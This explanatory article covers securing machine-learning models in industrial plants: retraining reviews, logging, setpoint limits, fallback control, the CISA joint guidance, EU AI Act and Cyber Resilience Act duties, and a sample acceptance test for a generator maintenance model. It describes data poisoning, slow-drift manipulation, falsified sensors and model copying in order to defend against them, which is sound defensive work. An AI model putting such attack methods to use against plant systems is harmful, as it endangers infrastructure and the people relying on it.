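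Reviewing each model change takes considerable staff time and leaves the plant running an older model in the meantime. CISA's April guide describes a change procedure with five reviews, covering engineering, safety, physical constraints such as power and weight, operations, and maintenance. Staff also make a full backup before and after each change. If each review takes three hours, weekly retraining uses 780 hours a year, nearly half a full-time job, while monthly retraining uses 180. A plant could allow a shorter review for retraining that changes the model only slightly, but a patient attacker would then try to keep each change small enough to qualify.

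### Knowing which models exist and what they did

An inventory of AI models helps a plant respond to an attack faster, though it doesn't prevent one. It lists each model's version, the sensors and dates its training data came from, and the equipment the model can write to. If technicians find that a level sensor gave false readings from 3 to 17 May, they can look up which models were trained on those readings. CISA and its partners also advise listing the components that rely on each model. Keeping the inventory current takes regular work, and the plant may not know about AI inside equipment it bought.

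Recorded inputs and outputs help engineers locate an attack. They run the inputs through a clean copy of the model and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If the outputs differ, someone has probably altered the running model or its output. If they match, either the inputs were false or the model was already bad when the plant approved it. Storing 100 inputs a second at eight bytes each takes about 25 gigabytes a year, so storage is cheap except for camera images. The plant has to protect these records because they contain the input-output pairs that someone needs to copy the model. CISA and its partners also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

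### Limits that the model cannot change

The range and rate limits in the tank example restrict one setpoint, and permissions can restrict everything else. CISA's April guide mentions separate read and write permissions for individual data tags, the named values inside a PLC. If an optimiser can write only the tank's target level, an intruder who takes it over can't use its account to silence an alarm. Older controllers may not support such permissions, in which case the plant would need a gateway in front of them to filter commands.

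A limit on total setpoint movement would stop the attacker in the tank example from wearing out the pump and valve with constant changes. If the PLC allows 2 metres of movement a day, it blocks further changes before the first swing from 1 to 3.1 metres is complete. The same limit would hamper the optimiser when a burst main makes demand jump, so operators need a way to raise it from a panel that the model can't reach.

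### Running without the model

Falling back to conventional control protects against any attack that works through the AI model, whether the attacker poisoned the model, manipulated its inputs or planted a backdoor in it. It doesn't help if the conventional controller reads the same falsified sensor. The plant then needs manual control and an independent measurement.

Switching from an optimiser back to the old controller can disturb the process. If the optimiser has been holding a tank at 3 metres and the old controller's setpoint is still 2, an immediate switch would send a metre of water downstream. The old controller's setpoint should start at the current level and change gradually. An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose, so the plant has to be able to run safely on the old controller for weeks.

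CISA's April guide recommends reviewing incident response plans every quarter and testing them at least once a year. Practising more often uses little extra energy. If an optimiser saves 3 percent of a plant's energy, running without it for four hours a month raises energy use by less than 0.02 percent. Staffing costs more, because every shift needs people who can still run the process by hand.

### What agencies in seven countries advise

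The joint guidance of December 2025 comes from agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has four principles.

The first is to understand AI, including its particular risks and the training staff need. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

The second principle is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established technology may do the job. The NSA, which co-authored the guidance, summarises this as adopting AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). The principle also covers suppliers. Operators should use contracts to find out which AI features a product contains, where its models run and what happens to the plant's data. They should also control when those features are on. Vendors should tell customers about any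 sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes further than an ordinary vulnerability notice, because a poisoned model may contain no software flaw to report. The guidance also favours pushing data out of the OT network.

The third principle is governance and testing. Operators assign responsibilities, then test on dedicated equipment and on realistic non-production systems with real hardware before testing in production.

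The fourth is oversight and failsafe design. People should take part in critical decisions. When AI changes control logic, a person should step in at points set by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. Operators should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to a system without AI.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies mention data poisoning and adversarial inputs only briefly. Data poisoning appears in a list of data problems, and both appear as examples of what to add to a threat model. Right after the threat-model examples, the agencies ask operators to keep refining their models with new OT data. This is reasonable advice against drift, but every update also gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. The agencies recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, but an operator who keeps updating them also needs the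 safeguards for retraining.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act creates legal duties only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These closely match the four attacks on plant models. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must also declare each system's accuracy in its instructions.

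Systems that keep learning after they enter service have to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that retrains on every reading it did not flag arguably has such a loop.

The article does not specify what error rate or how much contamination a model must withstand. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will supply the details. One difficulty for plants is that the article covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, although mislabelled records do the same harm whether the cause is a mistake or an attack.

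The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, such as some pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
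| Safety component of machinery | Not directly; matching rules under the Machinery Regulation are due by 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk system already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |

The rule in the last row is generous to vendors, because one that lawfully sells one unit of a detector before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. Retraining makes this rule harder to apply, because a plant model can change a great deal while its design stays the same.

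The short list of critical infrastructure also includes road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Chemical plants aren't on it, however dangerous their processes, so AI in them is covered mainly when it forms part of a regulated product.

Much then depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union redefined in the same regulation. It now means a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems that only optimise performance have no safety function. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes this as narrowing the high-risk category. But the second half of the definition could cover an optimiser whose wrong setpoint would burst a pipe, and might even cover a maintenance model whose missed warning would wreck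 a generator.

Attack detectors may also escape high-risk classification, because a recital of the original 2024 Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Much of the research in this field therefore concerns models that Article 15 may never cover. Having a person approve the output does not change the classification, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' account of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

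The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies more widely because it covers most products with digital elements, whether or not their AI is high-risk. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to design products securely, draw up a software bill of materials and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, with most duties starting on 11 December 2027. For a plant, the main addition is that the vendor remains responsible after the sale. The Act doesn't cover a model that a plant trains solely for its own use, because that model is not a product on the market.

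### What the technical standards leave open

IEC 62443, the main international series on the security of industrial control systems, and NIST's guide to OT security cover networks, accounts and components. Their rules apply to a computer that runs a model just as they do to any other. They can help keep an intruder off the training server, but they don't specify how much contaminated data a detector must tolerate. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers attacks on models in detail, but it isn't a test standard for plants either.

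CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that international AI standards were aimed broadly at IT rather than OT. They listed three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, including baseline security requirements for AI models and a report on the data supply chain. Until standards specific to OT appear, a plant has to write its own test.

### An acceptance test for a maintenance model

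In the joint guidance's fictional assessment of a generator model, the goal is 30 days' warning, and success means 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in equipment effectiveness. An operator can measure these only after the model has been in use for some time, and they don't show how it behaves under attack. The only risk the assessment lists is that the company replaces equipment too early.

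Suppose a company runs 40 similar generators, which together fail about four times a year, and has records of 20 failures. Before any testing, it asks the vendor for documented error rates and limits, and for reports of tests under difficult conditions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists both as ways to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but a buyer can demand them by contract even where the Act doesn't apply. The company also asks where the training data came from, whether it can keep the previous version, and which outside connections the product makes. It gives the vendor normal records for adapting the model but withholds the records of all 20 failures so the vendor can't fit the model to them.

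The pass marks below are illustrative. The company runs every test on a copy of the system, apart from the last.

| Test | What the company does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Replays the 20 failures | A warning at least 30 days ahead in 18 of them |
| False warnings | Replays a year of normal records from all 40 generators | No more than 4 |
| Contaminated training data | Marks the records before 10 failures as normal, retrains, and replays the other 10 | The software rejects the file, or the model loses at most one warning |
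| Slow drift | Lowers one vibration reading by 1 percent a week during weekly retraining | Comparison with a frozen copy raises an alarm by the fifth week |
| Falsified sensor | Replays the 20 failures with one sensor showing normal readings, then repeats this for each sensor | At least 16 warnings, whichever sensor is false |
| Altered update | Changes one byte of the model file | The software refuses to load it |
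| Copying | Requests predictions in bulk from an account without permission | The system refuses and logs every request |
| Loss of the model | Disconnects it during a normal shift | Staff return to the fixed maintenance schedule before the shift ends |

A model that catches 95 percent of failures would pass the first test about 92 percent of the time, and one that catches 70 percent would pass only about 4 percent of the time. Twenty failures are too few to separate models that are much closer than that. A model that only just met the pass marks would give about 3.6 correct warnings and 4 false ones a year, so fewer than half would be correct. That many false warnings is tolerable if a warning sends a technician to check the bearing, but not if it stops the generator.

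The company doesn't test what happens when every sensor replays old readings, because no model could pass. To cover this case, a technician measures each generator's vibration once a month with a hand-held instrument.

After the tests, the model runs alongside the existing schedule for three months. The fleet would have about one failure in that time, so the trial mostly shows how many false warnings occur and whether staff can use the output. Once in service, the model may bring maintenance forward but not postpone it beyond the old schedule. The company gives up the savings from longer intervals, but a poisoned forecast can't delay a generator's scheduled service.

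The company switches the model off if any of these things happens:

- The model gives four false warnings in one quarter. With one expected, this would happen by chance only about once in 13 years.
- A hand-held measurement reveals a fault that the model missed.
- The fleet's average predicted life changes by more than 10 percent after an update, and no repairs explain it.
- An integrity check fails, or the vendor reports a break-in.

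The shift manager can make this decision without the vendor's consent, and maintenance returns to the fixed schedule. Engineers may reinstall an earlier version only if it predates the suspect data or update. Otherwise the model has to pass the whole test again, and that test is valid only if the vendor still hasn't seen the records of the 20 failures. Collecting records of 20 new failures would take about five years at four a year, so the company should give the vendor the scores but not the records.
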